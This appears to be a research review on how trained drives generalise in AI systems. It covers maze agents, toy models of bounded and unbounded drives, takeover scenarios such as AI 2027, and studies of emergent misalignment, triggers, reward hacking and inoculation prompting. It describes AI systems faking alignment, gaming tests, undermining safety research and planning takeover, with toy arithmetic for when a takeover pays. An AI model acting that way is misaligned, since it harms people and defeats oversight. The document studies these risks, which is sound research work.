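Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens to a drive when training moves on to another goal, which is closer to crowding out. They trained 12 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then retrained copies of these agents on a second goal, producing another 96 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Afterwards they put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

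Features of the first goal still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when the second goal had none of those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents ended up with a stronger drive toward it, and a much weaker drive toward the second goal's new feature than they would otherwise have had.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises those values until the goal reaches a target value $V$, and then stops. If all features are equally easy to learn, each stage changes the list of feature values $w$ by

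$$\Delta w = \frac{V - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

where $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. The fraction is the amount by which the goal's value falls short of the target, divided by its number of features. With a target of 4 and all values starting at 0, training on a red cross and then a black cross gives these values:

| Training so far | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
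|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When the second stage begins, the shape alone gives the black cross half of its target value, so "black" gains only 1 point instead of 2. The shrinking updates in Williams's rule have a similar effect. The second stage doesn't reduce the value of "red", so the agent ends up preferring the red cross, even though its most recent training was all on black crosses. Under the model's choice rule, it would go to the red cross about 73% of the time.

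Reversing the two stages in this example reverses the preference. Brown and Young found that order also had a strong effect in the real agents when the goals shared a feature. But order accounted for only a small part of the overall variation, since a version of the model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices almost as well. When Brown and Young fitted the full model only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

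In Chan's account of crowding out, a drive that stops earning reward loses influence because competing drives keep growing. In these mazes, the old drive kept much of its influence, and new drives stopped growing once the agent could reliably reach its goal. These results are evidence against rapid crowding out by reward alone, but they don't show what would happen if an agent could plan to avoid the situations that activate an old drive, or if training lasted much longer.

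The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give every object a single score. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. An agent with separate drives toward colours and shapes can therefore behave much as if it had a single ranking of objects, even if it never reflected on its drives and merged them. This is compatible with Mini and colleagues' finding that an agent's choices depended on context. Mini and colleagues measured how the agent's choice varied with the position of the cheese, whereas Brown and Young combined many episodes for each pair, which would average out most effects of position.

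It is still hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Brown and Young's agents usually gave more weight to shape than to colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both teams trained convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, with the same algorithm, PPO. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they couldn't measure how much an agent's preferences depend on chance.

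## Takeover scenarios of 2025 and whether mixed drives lead to extreme outcomes

Two widely read works of 2025 describe how the drives of an AI far more capable than people could lead to the deaths of nearly everyone. *AI 2027* is a scenario published in April, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a September book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Neither work assumes that the AI will have one simple goal, so the argument needs to show how a mix of drives could lead to such an extreme outcome.

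### How *AI 2027* describes an AI's motives

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through several generations of AI. Training first gives the model the identity of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Reinforcement learning on long tasks then distorts that identity. The model loosens its concept of honesty to allow convenient turns of phrase, and later accepts lying when a task requires it.

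Some means also become ends. At first, the model gathers information and resources because they help it assist people. Working out that connection every time uses computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves a drive to gather information and resources for their own sake.

In AI Futures Project's scenario, the AI generation called Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research. Its main drives are toward things like writing code that works, finding problems quickly and budgeting computing power, and it has less explicit drives toward knowledge and power. The scenario describes these as a "complicated mess" of drives balanced against one another. Agent-4 cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. A single copy doesn't mind being shut down, because that happens constantly in its work, but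 the collective of 300,000 copies protects itself for the same reasons that human organizations do.

In the ending of "AI 2027" that AI Futures Project considered more likely, Agent-4 has to decide what its successor, Agent-5, should pursue. It can't tell which of its preferences are real goals and which are urges it wouldn't endorse, so it puts off most of these questions and gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. This means accumulating power and removing threats first and settling the details later. Agent-5 and a Chinese AI later design a joint successor, which kills almost everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories. The joint successor then keeps bioengineered, human-like creatures in imitation offices, where they approve of everything they see, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

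So in this story a single goal appears even though Agent-4's drives never merge. Power is useful to Agent-4 however it settles the conflicts among its drives, and it can pursue power before settling any of them. This route to a single goal doesn't depend on the coherence arguments, but it does require Agent-4 to give another AI exactly the goal it intends, which its own trainers failed to do with Agent-4.

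In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's creators, said the explanation for that success he was most confident in was simply that far more effort went into it. He guessed that Agent-4 put at least 1,000 times as much thinking into the problem as people had. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that passing on a drive toward power wouldn't be enough, because Agent-5 might then seek power at Agent-4's expense, so the goal has to refer to Agent-4.

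Lifland also recalled giving a probability of only about 10% or 20% to the particular motives in the story, in which useful subgoals become ends in themselves. He didn't think any specific guess about an AI's goals could be likely. The scenario therefore shows one way mixed drives could lead to an extreme outcome, but it is little evidence that they would.

### Goals that are weighed and goals that take turns

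*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, lists goals an AI might pursue: what its developers wrote down, what they meant, a distorted version of either, reward itself, proxies for reward, or something else. Kokotajlo also describes two ways an AI might combine several of these.

In a weighted compromise, the AI always cares about both goals and trades them off against each other, like a person who gives 10% of their income to charity. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and the other otherwise. Kokotajlo's example is a company that maximizes profit but would switch to disaster relief if people nearby were begging for help. If the company were weighing the two goals, it would already be donating to relief elsewhere or preparing for a disaster at home.

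The if-else compromise is close to shard theory's context-activated drives. Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave an 80% probability that if-else compromises would feature prominently in the motives of Agent-3, the generation before Agent-4, and their colleague Thomas Larsen gave 90%. For weighted compromises, Kokotajlo gave 40%, Lifland 80% and Larsen 90%. The scenario describes Agent-4's drives as balanced against one another, which is closer to a weighted compromise.

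Whether an AI's goals take turns or are weighed against each other affects how well a drive protects people. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, an AI seeks reward in 95% of circumstances and follows its written rules only in the 5% where those rules are explicit and unambiguous. A plan that harms people slowly or indirectly might never trigger the rules. If the goals were weighed instead, concern for people would count against every harmful plan, but only in proportion to its weight. Kokotajlo adds in a footnote that an AI whose goals take turns can often gain by rewriting itself to weigh them.

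Real agents may not follow such simple rules. Kokotajlo describes a maze network as having learned to go to the top-right corner and to look for cheese only once it was there. But when Mini and colleagues measured a network trained in this way, it usually reached the cheese even when the cheese lay outside the corner region. Kokotajlo also allows for drives that are stable only within a normal range. Outside that range, an AI might act competently but unpredictably, or abandon its goals.

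### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same end

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow an AI through training and can't choose the drives that result, so a very capable AI will probably want things that have little to do with human welfare and could harm people without hating them. Their argument doesn't rely on guessing which drives the AI will have.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the book's website, compares people's position relative to a powerful AI with chimpanzees' position relative to people. People have plenty of space but still destroy chimpanzee habitat incidentally, because they can keep what they have and expand as well. A powerful AI likewise wouldn't have to choose between the resources of Earth and those elsewhere. Leaving people alone would mean giving up only a small share of those resources, but the AI would still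 need some reason to do it.

This argument requires that the AI can always use more resources and that its drives give people too little weight to matter. According to the page, the outcome would probably be grim even if the AI could be fully satisfied. Whether that is right depends on the mathematical form of the drives, as a small example shows.

### Dividing 100 units

The cleaning robot that divided its hours between clearing rubbish, with a weight of 0.6, and helping staff, with a weight of 0.4, can divide 100 units of resources in the same way. Everything again goes to rubbish if value grows in proportion to the units spent. If value grows with their logarithm, the robot chooses $x$ units for rubbish to maximize

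$$0.6\ln x + 0.4\ln(100-x)$$

It does best when the last unit spent on each activity adds the same amount:

$$\frac{0.6}{x} = \frac{0.4}{100-x}, \qquad x = 60$$

If each drive is satisfied at 10 units, 80 are left over.

| How value grows | Rubbish | Staff | Other drive | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100 | 0 | – | 0 |
| With the logarithm | 60 | 40 | – | 0 |
| Levels off at 10 units each | 10 | 10 | – | 80 |
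| The same, plus a drive of weight 0.01 that never levels off | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 |

The last row adds a drive toward something like collecting spare parts. It is too weak ever to override the other two in a direct conflict, but the AI uses all the resources they don't require to satisfy it. A mixture is therefore only as bounded as its least bounded planning drive. An AI with hundreds of drives could have 99% of them satisfied and still use all the resources it can get.

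The robot that values resources logarithmically still always wants more, since each doubling of its resources adds 0.69 to the total value. But it accepts less risk than a robot that values resources in proportion to their amount. Suppose each robot holds 100 units safely and could attempt a takeover that would leave it with 10,000 units if it succeeded and 1 unit if it failed. With proportional value, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 1%. With logarithmic value, the chance has to be above 50%. A robot whose drives are all satisfied at 20 units has nothing to gain from trying.

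### Spending the rest on certainty

The satisfied robot could still gain from a takeover if its 20 units aren't safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it will lose them, because people might shut it down or a fire might destroy the building. A takeover that ended this danger would then be worthwhile if its chance of success were above 90%. Bounded drives would therefore make the robot wait for good odds, but they wouldn't rule out a takeover.

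The joint successor in *AI 2027* behaves much like this. It waits unusually long before turning on people, because it cares about succeeding reliably and gathering more power improves its chances. Lifland said on AXRP that the AI wanted to be extremely sure it could survive without people, and he mentioned solar flares and asteroids as remaining dangers.

The robot could also spend its spare units on protection. If every 10 units halves the chance of loss, spending all 80 reduces it from 10% to about 0.04%. The chance never reaches zero, so a robot that maximizes the probability of keeping its drives satisfied always has a use for another unit.

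Two things could stop the robot from putting more and more units into protection. First, it could be a satisficer about safety as well as about rubbish. If it accepts any plan that is at least 95% safe, it uses 10 units and stops. Second, it could have a drive to leave things alone, and this drive can be surprisingly weak and still work. Suppose fully satisfying the two main drives is worth 1 in total. The first 10 units of protection are then worth 0.05, the next 10 are worth 0.025, and so on. The robot stops adding protection when another use for the units is worth more.

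| What limits the spending on protection | Spent on protection | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 0 |
| A drive worth 0.001 for every 10 units left alone | 60 | 20 |
| A drive worth 0.01 for every 10 units left alone | 30 | 50 |
| Accepting any plan that is 95% safe | 10 | 70 |

If the robot's interest in rubbish never levelled off, a drive worth 0.01 would save none of the resources, because clearing 10 more units of rubbish would always be worth more. Here it saves half of them because the value of extra protection shrinks so quickly. The objection that a satisfied agent will spend the rest on security therefore holds, but only for an agent with no other drive that bears on the spare resources.

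That protection disappears if people are the danger. Leaving 50 units to people who might shut the robot down, or build a rival to it, would put the robot at greater risk, and the weak drive would have to outweigh that added risk too. The weak drive would be most likely to prevail once the robot was so secure that people could no longer threaten it.

### What optimizing an imperfect goal does

The robot's weights might be wrong by its designers' standards, or might leave out something the designers care about. Several formal results concern the harm this can do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied proxies that include only some of the features that matter to people. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the 2020 result as showing that optimizing such a proxy can be arbitrarily bad under certain assumptions.

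Suppose people value clean floors, help and living space, each at the logarithm of its share of the 100 units. The logarithmic robot has drives only for floors and help, so it gives them all 100 units and leaves none for living space. Each halving of the living-space share lowers the total value to people by another 0.69, and the loss grows without limit as the share approaches zero. The robot has no drive against living space and takes it only because the units are useful elsewhere. If its drives levelled off at 10 units each, and it didn't want more protection, nothing would push the living-space share to zero.

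Karwowski and colleagues tested how often a proxy that starts out as a good guide later goes wrong. They randomly generated small environments with two to several hundred states. In each one, they had an agent optimize a proxy reward with increasing strength and measured a different, true reward. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward fell from an earlier peak. The percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate the risk in real systems, but their explanation for the drop applies more widely.

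Suppose the robot has an hour to fill and begins by doing nothing. Each minute of helping staff is truly worth 2 and each minute of clearing rubbish is worth 1, but the robot's proxy swaps the two values. Following the proxy, the robot first does more of both, with twice as much time on rubbish, until it fills the hour with 20 minutes of helping and 40 of clearing rubbish. This raises the true value from 0 to 80. From then on, the robot can increase the proxy only by moving minutes from helping to rubbish. When it spends all 60 minutes on rubbish, the true value has fallen to 60.

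As long as the robot has spare time, a roughly correct proxy leads it in a roughly correct direction. The damage starts when it reaches a limit and has to give up one thing for another. Karwowski and colleagues use the same geometry to derive a rule for stopping the optimization early, which provably avoids the fall. They also found that the fall is less severe in agents that give most weight to near-term reward.

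Means that turn into ends, as in *AI 2027*, can cause much greater losses. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly assumes she likes them, it will serve her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

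They then analyse an environment with three states, pictured here as a corridor, a lift and a floor full of waste paper. The robot waits in the corridor for the lift, which takes 100 steps on average to arrive. Riding the lift earns −1 and leads to the waste, which earns 100. The robot then returns to the corridor. Each round trip takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. The robot can also stay in the lift, which earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

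Now suppose the reward function also gives the robot 5 for being in the lift, because the lift is on the way to something good. By this proxy, a round trip earns about 1.03 per step and staying in the lift earns 5, so a robot that maximizes the proxy never leaves the lift.

Marklund and colleagues measure how far a proxy confuses means with ends by writing it as a mixture:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

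$r$ is the true reward of a state, and $V$ is its value, which includes the rewards that will probably follow. The share $\beta$ is the degree of confusion. With the numbers above, the robot stays in the lift once $\beta$ exceeds about 2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, has this result if the final reward is large enough and the wait for it is long enough.

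They also prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this confusion. If people compare single steps and take future reward into account, the method learns $V$ instead of $r$, however much data it has. They expect similar problems wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a low-reward state on the way to them is easy to stay in. But they proved the severe result only for the three-state example, and acknowledge that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings.

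These results assume that the agent maximizes a reward that counts every visit to a state equally. The tenth hour in the lift is worth as much as the first, so the best policy is to collect as much as possible of whatever scores highest. A robot whose drive levelled off after a few minutes in the lift would move on to the waste floor. The theorems show that optimizing a slightly wrong goal can be disastrous, but they don't show that drives learned from reward value every visit equally.

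### Whether drives have to be robust

In an essay on his website, TurnTrout, Turner argues that drives don't need to be exactly right. He describes a person's drive toward candy as a few thousand small rules. One rule grabs candy on sight, another sets candy as a goal when the person is hungry and could get some, and a third makes a hungry person's mouth water at the word "candy". The person would still like candy in the ordinary way if the third rule were deleted or applied at a different level of hunger.

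Turner contrasts the child who cares about working hard with one whose mother has made him care only about her evaluation of his behaviour. She would have to judge every plan the second child could think of correctly. The child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for plans that fool her. Turner writes that values "steer optimization; they are not optimized against," and concludes that an imperfect drive can be good enough.

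The candy example supports him only in part. The rules overlap heavily, so losing one leaves many others that lead to the same object. The robot that takes people's living space has no drive toward that object at all, which is a much bigger gap than one missing rule out of thousands. Turner accepts that this would be fatal in a powerful enough AI, writing that if a superintelligence mainly valued something like paperclips, didn't care about people and optimized the whole future hard, "then you're dead."

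Turner's other example has two students who both care about school, one slightly more about grades and the other slightly more about learning. He expects both to do well. In the allocation example, if value grows with the logarithm of the units given to each activity, changing the weights from 60 and 40 to 50 and 50 moves only 10 units. If value grows in proportion to the units, changing the weights from 51 and 49 to 49 and 51 moves all 100 from one activity to the other. Small errors in a drive therefore do little harm if each extra unit adds less than the one before. Turner's students have drives like that, since few people would give up all learning for one more mark.

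Turner also considers it a mistake to speak of maximizing a drive, because a drive may not rank outcomes. That reasonably describes a rule for grabbing candy on sight, but not the diamond-seeking agent he sketches in code at the end of the essay. The agent starts with no plan, generates five possible changes, accepts the first that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it can't find an improvement. This search is much safer than checking every possible plan, because the agent considers only changes that its world model generates. But the agent still ranks plans by how many diamonds they produce and has no rule for stopping when it has enough, so a drive can survive small errors, as Turner says, and still be unbounded.

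His argument also doesn't cover the lift example. A robot with a drive toward being in the lift isn't deceiving itself when it stays there, and it gets what the drive is for. Trainers using the true reward could correct this, since staying in the lift earns less than leaving it. They would have no such signal if the reward function were wrong, or if the robot first had the chance to stay after training ended.

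### Whether such systems would be fanatical

One reason to doubt that a capable AI would be a fanatical maximizer is that people and companies, which are also capable agents, don't usually pursue one thing at any cost. Kokotajlo recommends comparing future AIs with people and companies, as well as using formal models and studying present-day AIs. He describes many people and companies as rejecting options that obviously conflict with their stated principles, then choosing whichever remaining option brings the most profit, status or power. These principles concern the action itself, such as whether it misleads someone, not its consequences. In a discussion of the supplement's forum version, *What goals will AIs have*, its author wondered whether "traits", "principles" or "virtues" would have been a better word than "goals".

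Principles can limit an agent without changing the form of its drives. If the robot follows a principle against taking resources that people are using, it will leave them alone even if its interest in rubbish is unlimited. Training also gives an AI reasons to stop. Most tasks end when someone accepts the result, and an agent that keeps improving a finished report misses the chance to start the next one.

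But an agent learns to stop only where stopping was rewarded in training. Langosco and colleagues' agent kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use, because another key had always been useful in training. Money, computing power and information may be similar for an AI that does research, since having too much of them rarely makes a task go worse. If so, its drives to finish reports and write working code could be bounded while its drive to acquire resources is not.

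Principles that apply only to obvious cases also allow many harmful plans. If the robot recognizes 99 out of every 100 harmful plans and considers 1,000 harmful plans, it will miss 10, and it will choose one of these if that plan scores best on everything else. Kokotajlo expects training to weaken principles this way, because an AI that interprets "honest" loosely can complete more tasks. His comparison with companies suggests that human principles only partly survive similar pressure.

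So it is reasonable to doubt that training will produce an AI that sacrifices everything for one goal in every situation. But this doubt is a weaker objection to the two works of 2025 than it seems, because neither requires such an AI. Agent-4 follows most instructions, has dozens of drives and treats its rules as a company treats regulations. It becomes dangerous because its drives toward knowledge, influence and survival favor the same actions, and because none of its drives is to care about people.

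### Displacement without maximization

Bounded drives limit how much an agent takes, but they don't determine whom it takes from. Suppose the earlier robot, which needs only 20 units, has no interest in further protection. If people live on the 20 units that are easiest to use, and the robot gives people no weight, it will take those units even if empty ones would require only 1% more effort. It might then leave the other 80 untouched forever, but that wouldn't help the people who lived on the 20.

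Giving people a little weight can make a large difference in such a case, because it has to outweigh only the 1%. Lifland thinks this is a realistic possibility. On AXRP he put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, although many of the scenario's creators had been close to 50% when they wrote it. He said that keeping people alive would slow the AI's industrial growth only slightly, and that the AI could move them somewhere out of the way, such as Antarctica. It might keep them alive because it cared about them slightly, or because of a deal with aliens who cared about them.

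*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that small amount could come from training on human writing, or from partly successful efforts by developers. Either might leave AIs about as concerned for people as people would be for a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want the octopuses to die out if saving them took almost no resources and carried no risk. The essay predicts that people would survive on these terms but have no say in what happened to most of the world's resources.

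An agent might also have practical reasons to leave people alone even if it didn't care about them at all. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of gelada monkeys, which let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young. The wolves may protect the monkeys from other predators, and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, which are easier to catch. The essay argues that such arrangements can form even when one side is vastly stronger, as with people and bees.

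Filan described a similar argument about property from another of his guests, Guive Assadi, who argued that AIs that expect better AIs to replace them have a reason to respect the property of weaker parties, since they will be the weaker party one day. Lifland objected that intelligence has limits, so an AI near those limits needn't expect to be overtaken. Such practical reasons last only as long as the circumstances behind them. People keep bees because bees are useful, but the robots in *AI 2027* can do everything people can, so the AIs there would not have that reason to keep people.

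## Whether drives trained into language models stay in their context

The agents in the maze and coin experiments had only a few objects to pursue, so those experiments couldn't test whether training on one kind of act changes behaviour in unrelated situations. Researchers can test this in language models by training one on a narrow behaviour and then asking it about anything else. If the resulting drive is context-activated, the model's answers on other subjects should change little.

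### From insecure code to everything else

Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, 6,000 in this case. Each example paired a user's request for Python code with an answer that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for the holes, and the answers didn't mention them. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers, much as Williams's rule raises the probability of an action that has just earned a reward.

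The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts evoked coding. So the behaviour spread well beyond coding, but it was still about three times as common when prompts evoked that original context.

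Two control experiments showed that the insecure code alone can't explain the spread. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in other subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 bad answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other topics, and every set made the model broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

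Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which bears more directly on drives learned from reward. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and found significant misalignment in many of the subject areas they tried. Since a reward provides far less information than an example answer, they infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the network already represents it.

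A network could in principle learn only the bad behaviour it is trained on. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for this result by changing the learning schedule, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a network has separate internal directions for the narrow and the broad behaviour, and that training produces the broad one by default. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the Soligo group also looked for narrow solutions by penalizing departures from the original model's answers. So a narrow version of the behaviour seems to exist, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't usually produce it.

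The percentages in this research are less certain than the effect. Another model usually grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a different grader or threshold can substantially change the rate for the same answers, and that the rate doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Loss of ability can't fully explain the effect, though. Wang and colleagues cite a 14-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers were coherent.

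Harmless training data can also produce misaligned answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) got such answers by fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not by fine-tuning on popular ones. *Position* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 5.9% after training on aesthetic preferences, and compares it with the 4.0% another team found after training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the whole phenomenon brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely an artefact of answer length. With the lengths evened out, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

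### Misbehaviour that needs a trigger

One variant of the insecure-code experiment supports context activation quite strongly. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 insecure programs, where each request included a special string of characters, and 6,000 secure programs, where the requests lacked it. The model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned answers otherwise. But training on the secure programs taught the model this boundary directly, just as rewards for going right in situation B pulled B away from A in the toy example.

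In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three open models on harmful advice only, without the good examples. Every training request ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. Each cell below gives the rate of misaligned answers without the instruction and then with it.

| Model | Medical advice | Extreme sports | Finance |
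|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% / 22.8% | 2.5% / 25.0% | 16.3% / 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% / 13.0% | 1.3% / 8.8% | 13.8% / 21.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% / 12.2% | 2.5% / 26.3% | 6.3% / 32.5% |

After training on bad medical advice, the models hardly misbehaved without the tags, although the fine-tuning had never shown them a good answer. Saxena concludes that a trigger is enough to contain the behaviour. However, the models' developers had already trained them to be helpful in conversations without the tags, and that earlier training may have supplied the contrasting good answers. The models trained on finance misbehaved most without the tags, which Saxena attributes to ideas like risk and return appearing in many other subjects. That fits the account in which tendencies spread through shared features. The exact sports and finance rates are all multiples of 1.25%, as they would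 be if each came from 80 answers, so the smaller differences among them mean little.

Saxena also argues that the models respond to the trigger's meaning, but neither of two tests shows whether they respond to meaning or to shared words. Saxena's evidence is that rewording the instruction about the tags lowered the rate in one model only from 21.8% to between 10% and 11%, but the reworded instructions still mentioned both tags. In the second test, the trigger was the phrase "it looks like a duck", and every variation still mentioned a duck.

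Triggers can also form without anyone planning them. Dubiński and colleagues made a set of recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the others were safe. GPT-4o trained on a set with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the question was about making quick money in the maritime industry.

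Training on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations produced larger effects. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, but it rose to 25% when the instructions asked for the answer as a piece of Python text. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under those instructions was still 22.3%. The ordinary conversations taught the model when to behave well, but did much less to weaken the misbehaviour when the Python cue was present.

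Training on good examples afterwards works better than mixing them in. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned model on 120 secure programs, which reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, then tested it with the Python cue. The rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the cue but far below the rate after mixing. A trace of the behaviour therefore survived in its context, and even a rate this low would matter in a system that handles millions of requests.

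### Models that learn to game their tests

Developers don't normally train models on security holes, but they may reward bad behaviour by accident. Specification gaming, which most of this research calls reward hacking, is a common problem in coding tasks, where a program can sometimes pass its tests without solving the task. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) examined models that had learned such tricks through reinforcement learning. The models also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people, pretend to be aligned and undermine safety research.

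MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Both the safety training and the gaming mainly affected the models in situations like those where they took place.

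This could easily mislead a developer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of chats and 10% of agentic tasks, and safety training reduces these rates to 0% and 7%. On a test of 90 chats and 10 agentic tasks, the overall rate would fall from 10% to 0.7%, even though the rate on agentic tasks, where a model can do more damage, fell by only 30%.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread independently in Llama-3.3-70B. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at the available tricks in the instructions. Misalignment rose as the model learned to use the tricks, but not in runs where it never learned them.

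Wang and colleagues found that misbehavior spread less widely. A model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight. The test counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, and a model that cheats quietly may give few of those. Differences between the tests could therefore partly explain why the studies' results differ.

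### Permission in the prompt

MacDiarmid and colleagues also changed the models' training instructions to describe gaming the tests as acceptable. The models still learned to game them, but Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started using this technique, called inoculation prompting, to train its Claude models.

Tan and colleagues introduced the technique in October 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which normally teaches the model to do both. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

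They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Under Williams's rule, updates shrink as a behaviour becomes more probable. For example, if the probability of a Spanish answer is 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the instruction cuts the push toward Spanish to about a twentieth, while the push toward capitals stays the same.

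If this is right, an instruction should work only if it brings out the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the spread of misalignment from insecure code, while an irrelevant instruction didn't. Wichers and colleagues, in a parallel paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that prompts that bring out a trait more strongly before training tend to suppress it more afterwards. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often fail to bring out misalignment, possibly because the model refuses to follow them. "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" did better than the other prompts tested.

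Replications of the technique have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny found that models given the inoculation prompt ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to game. They note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

Inoculated models can also still show the behaviour when a trigger is present, often the inoculating instruction itself. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact came with a request for an unusual answer format, and the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. They inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the instruction was absent, four never called themselves Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. When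 it was present, the models did so in nearly all their answers.

Other instructions had the same effect less reliably. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced Hitler in up to 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning, also produced Hitler at substantial rates.

These experiments differ from Anthropic's in two ways that seem to matter. First, Anthropic's models learned from answers they had produced themselves under the same prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, the inoculation prompt later brought out misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Second, Anthropic's models reasoned in writing during training. In a test on DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training examples included written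 reasoning and 6.3% when they didn't. MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves found that inoculation failed when they added the prompt to finished answers and then fine-tuned on them.

Inoculation therefore works mainly by tying a drive more closely to a particular context. This helps if developers know the context and can keep the model out of it, but they can't list every phrase that might resemble the training prompt.

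### A character instead of a habit

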